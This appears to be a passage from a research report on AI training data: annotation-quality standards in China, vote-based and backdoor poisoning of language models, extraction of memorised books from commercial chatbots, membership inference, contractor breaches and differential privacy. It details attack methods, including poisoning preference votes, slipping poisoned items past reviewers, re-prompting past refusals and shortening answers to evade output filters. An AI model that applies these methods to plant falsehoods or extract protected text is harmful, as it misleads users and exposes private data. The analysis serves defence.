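Users who can vote on a chatbot's answers but can't write them may still be able to teach it a falsehood. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a user asks the chatbot to flip a coin and state a truth for heads or a falsehood for tails, then votes for the falsehood whenever it appears. If the company trains on these votes, the model may learn to repeat the falsehood even when the prompt doesn't mention a coin.

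In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, 100 such votes among 10,000 ordinary ones made it choose fake financial news in 73 per cent of multiple-choice questions, up from 34 per cent. Its general ability hardly changed. Open-ended questions were much harder to influence, and even when half of 10,000 votes were malicious, the model gave the false answer only 16 per cent of the time. The attack was more successful with computer code. After training on 2,000 votes, of which 200 were malicious, the model left out a basic security check in 60 per cent of its programs. The researchers think it is easier to strengthen a bad tendency that a model already has than to replace a fact it has learned. By that reasoning, a campaign of votes is more likely to make a chatbot favour one of two doses it might already have suggested than to make it invent one.

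## Rules for annotators and checks on their work

A developer can catch many annotation errors before training by having other people check each annotator's work. China's voluntary standard for this is GB/T 45674, *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025).

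The standard divides annotators into four roles. An executor labels the data, for example by choosing the better of two chatbot answers. A reviewer can reject a bad choice, such as a preference for an answer that tells a man to double his dose of heart medicine. If several executors judge the same pair of answers and disagree, an arbitrator decides. A supervisor samples everyone's work and watches for problems such as data theft.

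### Functional and safety annotation

The rules treat functional annotation, which teaches tasks, differently from safety annotation. The draft standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2024), includes an example of each. In the functional example, a traveller asks about Beijing and the annotator describes the city's history and sights.

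In the safety example, someone asks how to run a red light safely. The annotator writes that running a red light is illegal and dangerous, and that the driver should wait for green. For preference data, the annotator pairs this answer with a bad one that tells the driver to avoid surveillance cameras and go when no other vehicles are near.

The final version replaces the red-light example with requests for pirated software and for instructions to build a perpetual-motion machine. The Chinese list of risks includes serious scientific errors in services such as medical advice, which may explain the perpetual-motion example. The final version also names the provision that each bad answer breaks, which should help reviewers judge new cases.

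Some answers could belong to either category, such as one about a missed dose of heart medicine, which both explains a fact and prevents harm. The organiser of the work writes the annotation rules, so it has some freedom to decide which category such answers belong to, and therefore how closely anyone checks them.

### From the platform to the final check

GB/T 45674 requires organisers to check regularly for security flaws in the annotation platform and to keep logs that show who did what and when. With good logs, an investigator who catches a dishonest annotator can find every item that annotator touched. Organisers must also control who enters any workplace that annotators share, and secure the devices and network connections of those who work elsewhere.

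The organiser writes separate rules for functional and safety annotation. Both sets must cover the aims, data formats, methods and quality measures, and explain how to recognise a wrong annotation and respond to a security incident.

Annotators must take training and pass a test before they start. The test covers the law, the annotation rules, the platform, safety risks and data security. Organisers must repeat the training and test regularly and when the rules change substantially. They must suspend or remove anyone who fails. The test does not have to cover the subject of the work, so someone with no medical training could pass it and then write answers about heart medicine, although organisers should match tasks to people's abilities.

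Next, the organiser decides how many people it needs in each role and records who received which task. The executor and the reviewer of a task must be different people. When an annotator leaves or loses permission to work, the organiser must cut off her access to the platform and data at the same time.

Finally, people check the results, either directly or by sampling what an automated checker has examined. For every correction, the organiser records the old and new versions, who wrote each and when. Someone then checks the correction.

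Section 4.3 of the services standard, GB/T 45654, published in English as State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), contains a shorter set of rules on annotation:

- The executor and the reviewer must be different people.
- Someone must check a sample of each functional batch by hand. The company must redo the batch if the sample contains inaccurate content and discard it if the sample contains illegal content.
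- A reviewer must approve every safety item.
- Companies should store safety data separately from other data.

The last rule is a recommendation, so a company can pass an assessment without following it. Separate storage would make it harder to add the advice about avoiding cameras to the good examples by mistake.

### Changes from the draft

The final standard is looser than the draft in several ways, but it keeps the limit on faulty safety annotations.

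| Subject | 2024 draft | Final standard |
|---|---|---|
| Safety annotation as a share of the data | At least 30% recommended | At least 3% recommended |
| Items for each type of safety risk | No number | At least 200 recommended |
| Chinese-made annotation platforms | Preferred | No preference |
| Batches in which over 5% of safety items fail | Discard | Discard |
| One person with several roles in a task | Not allowed | Only executor and reviewer must differ |
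| People who spot-check results | Reviewers | Random annotators who did not work on the batch |
| Assessment of compliance | Includes interviews with annotators and random samples of data | Mostly a review of records and logs |

In a dataset of 100,000 items, the recommended amount of safety annotation fell from 30,000 items to 3,000. The agencies do not explain this in the standard. One possible reason is cost, because a reviewer has to approve every safety item. The draft listed three drafting organisations, none of them an AI company, while the final version lists about 40, including Baidu and Alibaba Cloud. Another possible reason is that a model trained on too many refusals may reject harmless questions, and GB/T 45654 limits such refusals to 5 per cent.

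The new figure of 200 items for each risk partly makes up for the cut. With 31 types of risk, it comes to 6,200 items, more than 3 per cent of any dataset smaller than about 207,000 items. But GB/T 45674 includes neither number among the results a company needs to pass its assessment.

The change to the roles is a clearer weakness, because an executor could now arbitrate a dispute about her own label. But choosing spot-checkers at random from outside the batch makes it harder for an annotator to arrange a lenient inspection.

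The agencies also removed the draft's separate sections on data security, access control and data transmission. The draft required organisers to anonymise sensitive personal information and let annotators see only the data for their own tasks. Other laws and standards may cover some of this, but organisers who read only the annotation standard won't find these requirements.

### Checking a sample of a batch

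Suppose a functional batch contains 10,000 items, of which 50 are illegal, and an inspector checks 200 at random. Each item drawn has a 99.5 per cent chance of being acceptable, so the chance of finding at least one illegal item is about

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The exact chance of finding an illegal item is slightly higher, 64 per cent, because an inspector does not check the same item twice. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) describes manual inspection as sampling without replacement. The batch would pass more than a third of the time with all 50 illegal items in it. The inspector would have to check about 580 items to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

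Neither Chinese standard sets a minimum sample size for annotation batches. An inspector who checked only ten items would find an illegal one about 5 per cent of the time, and the company would still have a record of the inspection to show an assessor.

The rule on inaccurate content even gives companies a reason to check less. If 2 per cent of the items in a batch contain ordinary mistakes, a sample of 200 will include at least one of them 98 per cent of the time, so a company that followed GB/T 45654 literally would have to redo almost every such batch. With a sample of ten, it would have to redo only about 18 per cent of them. GB/T 45674 is looser because it requires companies to redo inaccurate content but does not clearly require them to redo the whole batch.

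Acceptance sampling, one of two methods in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, avoids this problem by setting the sample size and the number of permitted errors in advance. For example, a company could accept a batch if a sample of 200 contains no more than seven errors. It would then accept about 95 per cent of batches with a 2 per cent error rate, but fewer than 1 per cent of batches with an 8 per cent error rate. The other method, a confidence interval, estimates the error rate. If a sample of 200 contains ten errors, the estimated rate is 5 per cent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3 to 9 per cent.

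*Compliance guidelines on data labeling for artificial intelligence*, a July 2025 draft from the China Electronics Chamber of Commerce, a trade association, proposes minimum samples for checking labelled data. The first check is whether every item is complete. The second covers at least 30 per cent of the most sensitive data and 15 per cent of the next class, and at least 98 per cent of the labels must be correct. A final check covers at least 5 per cent.

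These percentages depend on how private the data are, which is a poor guide to the harm a wrong label could do. An invented question about a dose of heart medicine contains no personal information, so it would probably fall into the lowest class, for which the Chamber of Commerce gives no percentage in the second check. The draft is also inconsistent about accuracy, accepting an error rate of 2 per cent in one place and suggesting a limit of 0.1 per cent in another.

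### Review by a second person

Safety items get a stricter check because a reviewer has to approve each one. If executors make mistakes in 10 per cent of items and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those mistakes, the share of faulty items that remains is

10% × (1 − 0.8) = 2%.

This assumes that reviewers catch every kind of mistake equally well. Suppose instead that half the mistakes come from a myth about missed doses that the reviewers also believe. They miss all of those and catch 80 per cent of the rest, so 5 + (5 × 0.2) = 6 per cent of the items remain faulty. If reviewers share every misconception, all 10 per cent remain faulty.

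Missed mistakes also weaken the 5 per cent limit, because the company can count only the failures that reviewers find. If 6 per cent of the safety items are faulty and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, they will reject 4.8 per cent, and the company can correct those items and keep the batch. Such reviewers would trigger the limit only if the true error rate exceeded 6.25 per cent. A strict reviewer can make her employer lose an entire batch, so some companies may prefer lenient ones.

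Reviewers would provide a more independent check if they labelled each item before seeing the executor's choice. In Wu's swapping experiment, people usually didn't notice when the website replaced the answer they had chosen. Reviewing someone else's label is a different task, but the result suggests that people accept a finished answer too easily.

Assessors under GB/T 45654 look at at least ten sets of task records to confirm that companies keep the two roles separate. If the same person had done both jobs in 5 per cent of tasks, a random sample of ten would reveal this only about 40 per cent of the time, but the check would still catch a company that routinely ignored the rule.

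### Carelessness, sabotage and shared faults

These controls work best against careless annotators. Clear rules prevent some mistakes, a second person catches some of the rest, and the logs show who needs more training.

Reviewers should also stop many attacks by a single annotator. The attacker in Rando and Tramèr's study needed to poison roughly 2,100 preference pairs, all of which would count as safety data. If reviewers caught 80 per cent of them, 420 would remain. That is about 1 per cent of the data, too few for most tested attacks. The attacker's name would also appear 1,680 times in the correction records. Comparing annotators' error rates would be an easy way to find her, but GB/T 45674 does not require it.

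An attacker has a better chance with functional data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, 90 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 were enough to plant a backdoor. If an inspector checks 200 items from each batch of 10,000, the samples will contain about two of the 90 on average. Even if the inspector recognises both as faulty and the company redoes the batches they came from, the poisoned examples in the other batches will remain.

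The controls are weaker against an executor and a reviewer who collude, because the reviewer can approve whatever the executor writes. Choosing reviewers at random makes collusion harder. If five of 100 annotators belong to a conspiracy, a randomly chosen reviewer has only about a 5 per cent chance of being one of them. But the standard requires random selection only for people who spot-check the results, so the reviewers who approve every safety item can be the executor's regular colleagues.

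Reviewers can miss errors caused by biased rules because they follow the same rules as the executors. If the rules for medical answers reward a confident tone more than a correct dose, a reviewer who follows them will reject careful answers, and stricter checks will make the data more consistently wrong. The standard requires functional rules to promote accuracy and objectivity, but it does not require a trial in which outside experts check the resulting labels for accuracy.

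AI annotation is the least regulated part of the process. If an organiser uses an annotation tool built on a generative AI service, GB/T 45674 requires only that the tool comply with the law on such services. The standard sets no accuracy test. An automated tool can also do the first round of checking before people sample its results, but it may repeat the mistakes of the tool that produced the labels.

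A larger sample helps little if the inspectors do not recognise the fault. Almost any sample of the UltraFeedback dataset would have included ratings affected by its scoring bug, yet the bug went unnoticed for months. Safety items are better protected in China, because assessors under GB/T 45654 check for a record that a person reviewed each one.

### Gold questions, repeated labels and experts

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage annotation, among other data practices, and largely lets them choose the checks. Developers in many countries use some combination of four methods.

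Gold questions are items with known answers that the organiser hides among ordinary tasks. Suppose an annotator gets 20 of them and must answer at least 18 correctly. Someone who is right 95 per cent of the time will pass about 92 per cent of the time, while someone who is right 70 per cent of the time will pass about 4 per cent of the time. The method is good at finding careless annotators. But a saboteur who answers honestly except when she sees a secret trigger will pass easily, and so will an annotator who shares a misconception with the person who wrote the gold answers.

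In repeated annotation, several people label the same item and the majority decides. In arbitration, two people label each item and a third settles their disagreements, which gives similar accuracy with less work. If each person chooses between two answers and is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the first two will both be wrong on 1 per cent of items and disagree on 18 per cent. The arbitrator will get a tenth of the disagreements wrong, which adds 1.8 per cent and brings the final error rate to 2.8 per cent. A majority vote of three has the same error rate, but it needs a third label for every item instead of about one in five. Neither method corrects a mistake that all the annotators share.

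GB/T 45674 requires arbitration of disagreements but does not require two executors to label the same item. A company that collects one label for each item will have few disagreements to settle. According to *数据标注产业发展研究报告* (2025), an industry report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), leading companies go further by cross-checking annotators' work and adding automated quality checks. CAICT does not give error rates with and without these checks, so the report does not show how well they work.

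Expert panels are the best way to catch errors that annotators make because they all lack the same knowledge. A pharmacist is more likely than an ordinary annotator to notice that a double dose is dangerous. The Chamber of Commerce would require annotators in fields such as medicine and finance to hold a professional qualification, which the national standard does not require. Experts' judgments are less decisive on questions of taste, because when experts and ordinary annotators disagree, it is unclear which group is right.

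The evidence is better for having people check suspicious items. If Gemini's judgements in the *First-Order In-Context Shapley* audit of HH-RLHF were correct, a reviewer who started with the flagged labels would find more than twice as many errors in the same time as one who chose labels at random. *RLTHF* reported an improvement from changing disputed labels, which also supports this approach. Both results come from preference data, where errors are common, so the benefit may be smaller in a cleaner dataset.

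The number of errors confirmed in that audit depended heavily on whether two or all three of the AI reviewers had to agree. A company that reports an error rate should therefore explain how it settled disagreements.

### China's plans for the industry

China's National Development and Reform Commission and three other government bodies set a target for the annotation industry to grow by more than 20 per cent a year by 2027 in their *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of the Data Labeling Industry* (2025). Huanqiu's *国家首次系统谋划 这一新兴产业年均复合增长率将超20%* puts the industry's size in 2023 at about 80 billion yuan. By 2025, according to CAICT, the seven cities chosen as national annotation bases had 58,000 annotation workers.

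The policy could improve the quality of annotation. The NDRC calls for national occupational standards, skill certificates, better tools for reviewing labels, and procedures for identifying security risks and responding to emergencies. In its introduction to the translation, Georgetown's CSET concludes that the government envisions a high-tech industry of well-educated specialists instead of one that relies on poorly paid and often poorly educated workers. Such specialists would help with subjects such as medicine, where training in the annotation rules is not enough.

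Some local plans reward volume instead. CAICT describes a draft policy in the city of Haikou that would pay companies with at least 200 annotation workstations 10,000 yuan a year for each one, for up to two years. Hefei aims to annotate 3,000 terabytes of data by the end of 2027. Targets like these are easier to measure than accuracy, but they give companies little reason to pay for a second reviewer. A newer national policy, which CSET translated in draft as *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026), aims to supply more and better datasets for training AI in particular industries. The government released the final version in June 2026.

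CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) describes the labelling and sampling procedures in China's standards as rigorous, but raises much the same doubts about compliance as the centre's introduction to the services standard. It also criticises the national standards body for becoming less transparent. This matters to annotation companies and their customers because they must read a standard before writing its requirements into a contract.

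## How training data leak and how leakage is limited

Training data can leak through a finished model's answers or from the computers and people that handle the data. The two channels need different defences, because a company could guard its servers perfectly and still release a model that reproduces a forum post about a woman's heart medicine from its training data.

### Memorisation and extraction

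A model has memorised a passage when the passage is stored in its parameters, and extraction means getting the model to write it out. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes the two because a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract. Failing to extract a passage is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorised it.

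Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, describe the usual test. A researcher takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50, about 38 words. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token:

P = q(y₁) × q(y₂) × … × q(y₅₀),

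where each q takes into account all the text before that token. If every q is 0.9, the model writes the whole passage about once in 190 tries. If every q is 0.99, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

Extra copies of a passage matter so much because small gains in these probabilities multiply. Larger models also have more parameters to store particular passages as well as general patterns. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) credits the early evidence to Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who extracted exact training text from a language model in 2021 and showed a year later that extraction increases with model size and the number of copies.

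Chatbots are harder to test for leakage because they answer a prompt instead of continuing it. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got around this by asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. The chatbot eventually produced other text, including passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched pages on the web.

### Whole books from commercial chatbots

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If it refused, they kept repeating the request with random changes to the spelling, capitals and word order. Once a model complied, they kept asking it to continue, without supplying any more of the book.

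The table shows their best results for the first Harry Potter novel. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The team used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. They chose mostly books that an open model was known to have memorised, yet most attempts recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book. Newer models have since replaced all four. The results prove that a commercial chatbot can store a whole book, but they reveal little about the risk to a forum post, because Harry Potter is widely copied and quoted online and the woman's post may appear only once.

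A chatbot may still contain a text that it refuses to recite. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of Llama-3.1-405B, an open model. The version straight from pre-training readily reproduced passages from books, but the chatbot version hardly did. After they fine-tuned the chatbot on novels by Haruki Murakami, it reproduced most of what the first version could.

They did the same with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, training each to expand plot summaries into full passages, and then gave the models summaries of other books. Before this training, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, some exact passages were longer than 460 words, and training on Murakami's novels alone was enough to elicit text by more than 30 unrelated authors. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels had about the same effect, but training on machine-written stories had little. Liu and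 colleagues conclude that training on real literature reactivates text the models stored during pre-training.

Their most quoted figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90 per cent of a book, is much less reliable. Cooper, who also worked on the Harry Potter study, objects that it counts any run of five matching words. The researchers generated 100 passages for each excerpt, so they compared each book with generated text about 100 times its length. The summaries also followed the order of the original sentences and could have contained clues to their wording.

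Liu and colleagues' published breakdown supports this objection. When they tested books by authors outside the fine-tuning data, the models covered 48.5 per cent of the average book. But 77 per cent of the covered words were in runs of fewer than ten words, and only about 12 per cent were in runs of 20 or more. Counting only runs of 20 or more words, the models reproduced roughly 6 per cent of the average book. They reproduced much more of some books. GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

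Liu and colleagues tested whether the matches could be due to chance by comparing the test books with unrelated books and with text generated for those books. As described, neither comparison measures how many short matches a model would produce from a detailed summary of a book it had never seen.

### Telling memory from a good guess

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose a general way to settle such arguments. They run the same test on training text and on similar text that the model cannot have seen. If the model reproduces both equally often, the test does not measure memorisation.

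One test of memorisation used OLMo 2, whose training data are public, and Wikipedia articles from before and after its training. The model correctly completed 7.5 per cent of ten-token endings from articles in its training data, but also about 1.8 per cent of those from articles it had never seen. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length was therefore guessing. Longer passages are much harder to guess, so researchers usually require 50 tokens.

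That requirement suits copyright disputes better than privacy, because a name, a medicine and a dose can fit into ten tokens. A chatbot that supplied the right medicine for the woman's name would expose her condition, even if a researcher could not tell whether the answer was memorized or a guess. A tester could check for memorization by comparing how readily the model links her name with her own medicine and with several others.

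The same method can also detect memorised text that is practically impossible to extract. For books in Llama 3.1 70B, the team calculated that a 50-token passage counted as memorised if its probability exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ depending on the book. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would count as memorised for any of these books, yet someone generating a million answers a second would wait about three million years to see it. Nobody could realistically extract such a passage with ordinary questions, but someone who can fine-tune the model might, since fine-tuning can make stored text far more likely to appear.

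### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. This can reveal private information even if the model never repeats the record. For example, if a developer trained a model only on heart patients' files, confirming that a woman's file was among them would reveal that she is a heart patient.

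The attack works because models usually predict text better if they saw it in training. But they also predict commonplace sentences well without having seen them. The strongest attacks correct for this by training many "reference" models, some with the text and some without, to learn how well a model can be expected to predict it in each case.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to about a billion parameters, to test how well membership inference attacks work. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

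In ordinary training, with one pass through the data, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model, so bigger models were not consistently easier to attack. Repetition had a clearer effect. Training a small model twice on half the text, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 for attacks that use no reference models and need much less computation. Hayes and colleagues explain that those studies took their unseen texts from after the model's training cutoff, so an attack could do well just by detecting newer topics or vocabulary. In fairer tests, these attacks often did little better than guessing. Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* that existing methods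 often mistake unseen text for training text, and propose adjusting the model's probabilities to reduce these errors.

An average can also hide the risk to individual records. Hayes and colleagues found that records used late in training tended to leak more easily. They also found no correlation between the records their attack identified as training data and those they could extract, so a developer who tests for only one kind of leak could miss the other.

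So the woman on the forum cannot use any outside test to determine reliably whether a commercial model was trained on her post. The developer's source records, if it kept any, would be much better evidence.

### Exposed databases and published keys

Someone with access to a company's files can read its data directly, without extracting it from a model. In January 2025 the security company Wiz reported that it had found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. The database contained more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys, and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company. Wiz showed that outsiders could have read the data, but did not prove that criminals had. The database belonged to the live chatbot service, so the incident does not show that DeepSeek's training data leaked.

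Some secrets are public before a developer collects them. Programmers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in the code of web pages, where crawlers copy them. In February 2025 Truffle Security, which makes software for finding such keys, reported that a single Common Crawl archive contained nearly 12,000 that still worked. Many appeared on more than one page, which makes memorisation more likely. Removing a key from the training data keeps it out of the new model, but anyone can still download the archive, so the owner has to cancel the key.

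### Breaches at annotation contractors

Annotation companies hold sensitive data and instructions from their clients, as well as personal information about their own workers. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a large annotation company, kept confidential work for clients such as Meta and Google in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some of the documents contained workers' personal details. Here too, there was evidence that the data were exposed but not that anyone stole them.

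A more serious breach occurred in 2026 at Mercor, which recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed the breach, which may have exposed company and user data, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The attackers had hidden malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI models. This was software tampering rather than training data poisoning, although news reports called the library "poisoned".

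According to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and that the breach may have revealed how leading developers train their models. The article also describes a class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people.

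Many other details of the Mercor breach are allegations. Bindley (2026), in *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*, counted at least seven class actions against Mercor by late April. The breach allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs also object to how Mercor collected and shared the data.

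The largest figure comes from the extortion group Lapsus$, which claimed to be selling four terabytes of Mercor's data, including databases and source code. This is weak evidence of what the attackers took, because criminals selling data have an incentive to exaggerate. ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach* reports that Mercor had not said publicly which kinds of personal information the attackers might have accessed.

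The allegations about screenshots and biometrics matter even if the courts reject some of them. A company that monitors its annotators closely, perhaps to catch those who secretly use chatbots, accumulates private data that a thief can steal. It can limit the damage from a theft by collecting less data and deleting it sooner.

### Removing copies and personal details

Removing duplicates is already a routine step in filtering, and it is one of the easiest ways to reduce memorisation. However, a filter may miss reworded copies, and a model can still memorise text that appears only once.

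Developers can also undo part of the benefit by repeating high-scoring pages, as in the Olmo 3 example. They could avoid this by never repeating pages that contain personal information.

Another approach is to remove the personal details. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652, 2025) requires companies to have a classifier that recognises private and sensitive information in text. It only recommends removing or disguising the details that identify people, and assessors treat this as optional. The standard mentions pseudonyms and k-anonymity, which makes each person's record indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others.

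These techniques work best on tables with fixed columns. A program can easily replace the woman's name in her post, but she may also mention her town, job and operation date, which together could identify her. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, cite several studies as evidence that simple anonymisation gives too little protection.

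### Encryption, access control and separate systems

GB/T 45652 is stricter about protecting stored files. Companies must encrypt training data while moving them between systems, and assessors expect identity checks, access controls and backups. Companies must also have rules for deleting data and must promptly delete temporary files left over from filtering fine-tuning data. The standard only recommends overwriting or physically destroying deleted data so that nobody can recover them.

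Each measure stops a different kind of leak. Encryption protects a file that a thief intercepts or copies from a disk, but it doesn't protect the file from malicious code inside a program that has already decrypted it. Access control limits how much one stolen password can open. Backups protect against loss, but they also create more copies that the company must guard and eventually delete.

GB/T 45654, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, also requires companies to separate the environment where they train a model from the one where it answers users, to prevent leaks and improper access. They can use different machines or divide the same machines with software. Someone who breaks into the chatbot's servers should then be unable to reach the training files.

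This separation is sensible, but it has two gaps. Users' conversations begin on the live system, so an exposed log like DeepSeek's can reveal them before anyone selects them for training. The company also has to copy the trained model to the live system, including any passages the model has memorised.

Companies can try to catch those passages with a filter on the chatbot's answers. Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to such filters. But Ahmed and colleagues found that limiting the length of each answer helped them get past filters. A filter on a company's website also doesn't apply to copies of the model that people download.

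### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one record. It is the only measure described here that comes with a mathematical guarantee about the finished model. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, give the standard definition. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

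Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from randomness in the training method. Let D include the woman's post, let D′ have something else in its place, and let S be the set of models that would output the name of her medicine when asked about her. Suppose training on D′ would produce such a model by chance in one of every million training runs. If ε is 2 and δ is zero, training on D would produce one in at most 7.4 of every million runs, because e² is about 7.4.

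A smaller ε therefore means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of only about 1.1. At ε = 2, someone guessing which of two equally likely datasets the developer used could still be right up to 88 per cent of the time. The term δ is an extra probability that the rest of the formula does not cover, and developers try to keep it tiny.

The usual method is to calculate how each example would adjust the model's parameters at each training step, shrink any adjustment larger than a fixed limit (clipping), and then add random noise to the combined adjustment. Clipping stops one unusual example from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

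### What privacy costs in quality

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, an open model with one billion parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *VaultGemma*, give its guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They tested about a million training samples for memorisation by prompting the model with the first 50 tokens of each and checking whether it produced the next 50, and detected none. They detected memorisation in every ordinary Gemma model they tested, though less in the newer ones.

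VaultGemma's privacy protection greatly reduced its quality. The table compares the model with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test (score in per cent) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

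Google's researchers put the gap at roughly five years of progress. Training also took a great deal of computation, because noise does less damage when it is averaged over more examples. The model has only a billion parameters, but it trained for 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, or roughly 53 trillion tokens counting repeats. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model used 33 trillion.

General knowledge suffered most, as one would expect from the definition. In a Google blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that appeared in only one training sequence, but can learn one that appeared in many. The method cannot distinguish a private fact from a rare public one, so it hides both the woman's prescription and an obscure drug interaction.

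Ramesh and colleagues found that such models often state something false instead of leaving out what they have not learned. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on Wikipedia articles at different privacy levels and had it write articles on the same subjects. A second model then checked each claim.

| Privacy level | Correct claims, articles on AI | Correct claims, articles on science |
|---|---|---|
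| No differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The differences are modest, and the one for AI articles at ε = 16 was not statistically significant. The gap was larger when people checked the claims. In the more accurate articles on AI, the original Wikipedia text supported 54 per cent of the ordinary model's claims but only 32 per cent of the private model's, even at the looser setting of ε = 16. The researchers found that the noise spreads probability over more of the possible next words, including wrong ones. VaultGemma also made more false statements than ordinary Gemma models. A hospital that chose a private model to protect patients' records might therefore get more wrong answers about doses.

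VaultGemma's guarantee also covers less than it seems to, because it protects each sequence separately rather than all of a person's data. Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. If the woman's post appeared in seven sequences, the limit on its combined effect would be a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, instead of 7.4. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where a developer knows which data belong to whom. Developers rarely know this about data from the open web.

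### Differential privacy and poisoned data

A method that limits the influence of one private post also limits the influence of one poisoned post. The difficulty is that attackers can plant many. Suppose δ is zero and an attacker changes k records, one at a time. Each change can multiply the probability of a bad result by at most e^ε, so after k changes

Pr[M(poisoned data) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(clean data) ∈ S].

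Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned records. For that many records and ε = 2, the factor is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷. Since no probability can exceed 1, a limit this loose rules out nothing. To keep the factor down to 2, the developer would need an ε of about 0.0028, some 700 times smaller than VaultGemma's. The actual limit is slightly looser still, because the documents in that experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so each would fill more than one of VaultGemma's sequences, and because δ is above zero.

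In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved that an attacker who changes k records in the training data of a differentially private model can reduce the average distance between the trained model and the attacker's goal by a factor of at most e^(kε). At ε = 0.01, a tenfold reduction requires changing at least 231 records. At ε = 2, the proof rules out a tenfold reduction only when the attacker changes a single record.

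An attack can fail even when the guarantee is too weak to rule it out. In tests on simple models, Ma and colleagues' attacks did less damage than the theory allowed. Jagielski and colleagues found that ordinary backdoor attacks on image classifiers worked poorly once training clipped each example's effect, even without added noise. They then designed poisoned images that clipping affected less, and these worked much better. Clipping may therefore stop only attackers who have not planned for it. Souly and colleagues did not use differential privacy. Repeating their experiment with clipping and noise would show how many documents an attacker needs to poison a model like VaultGemma.

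## Data-security and personal-information law for AI training

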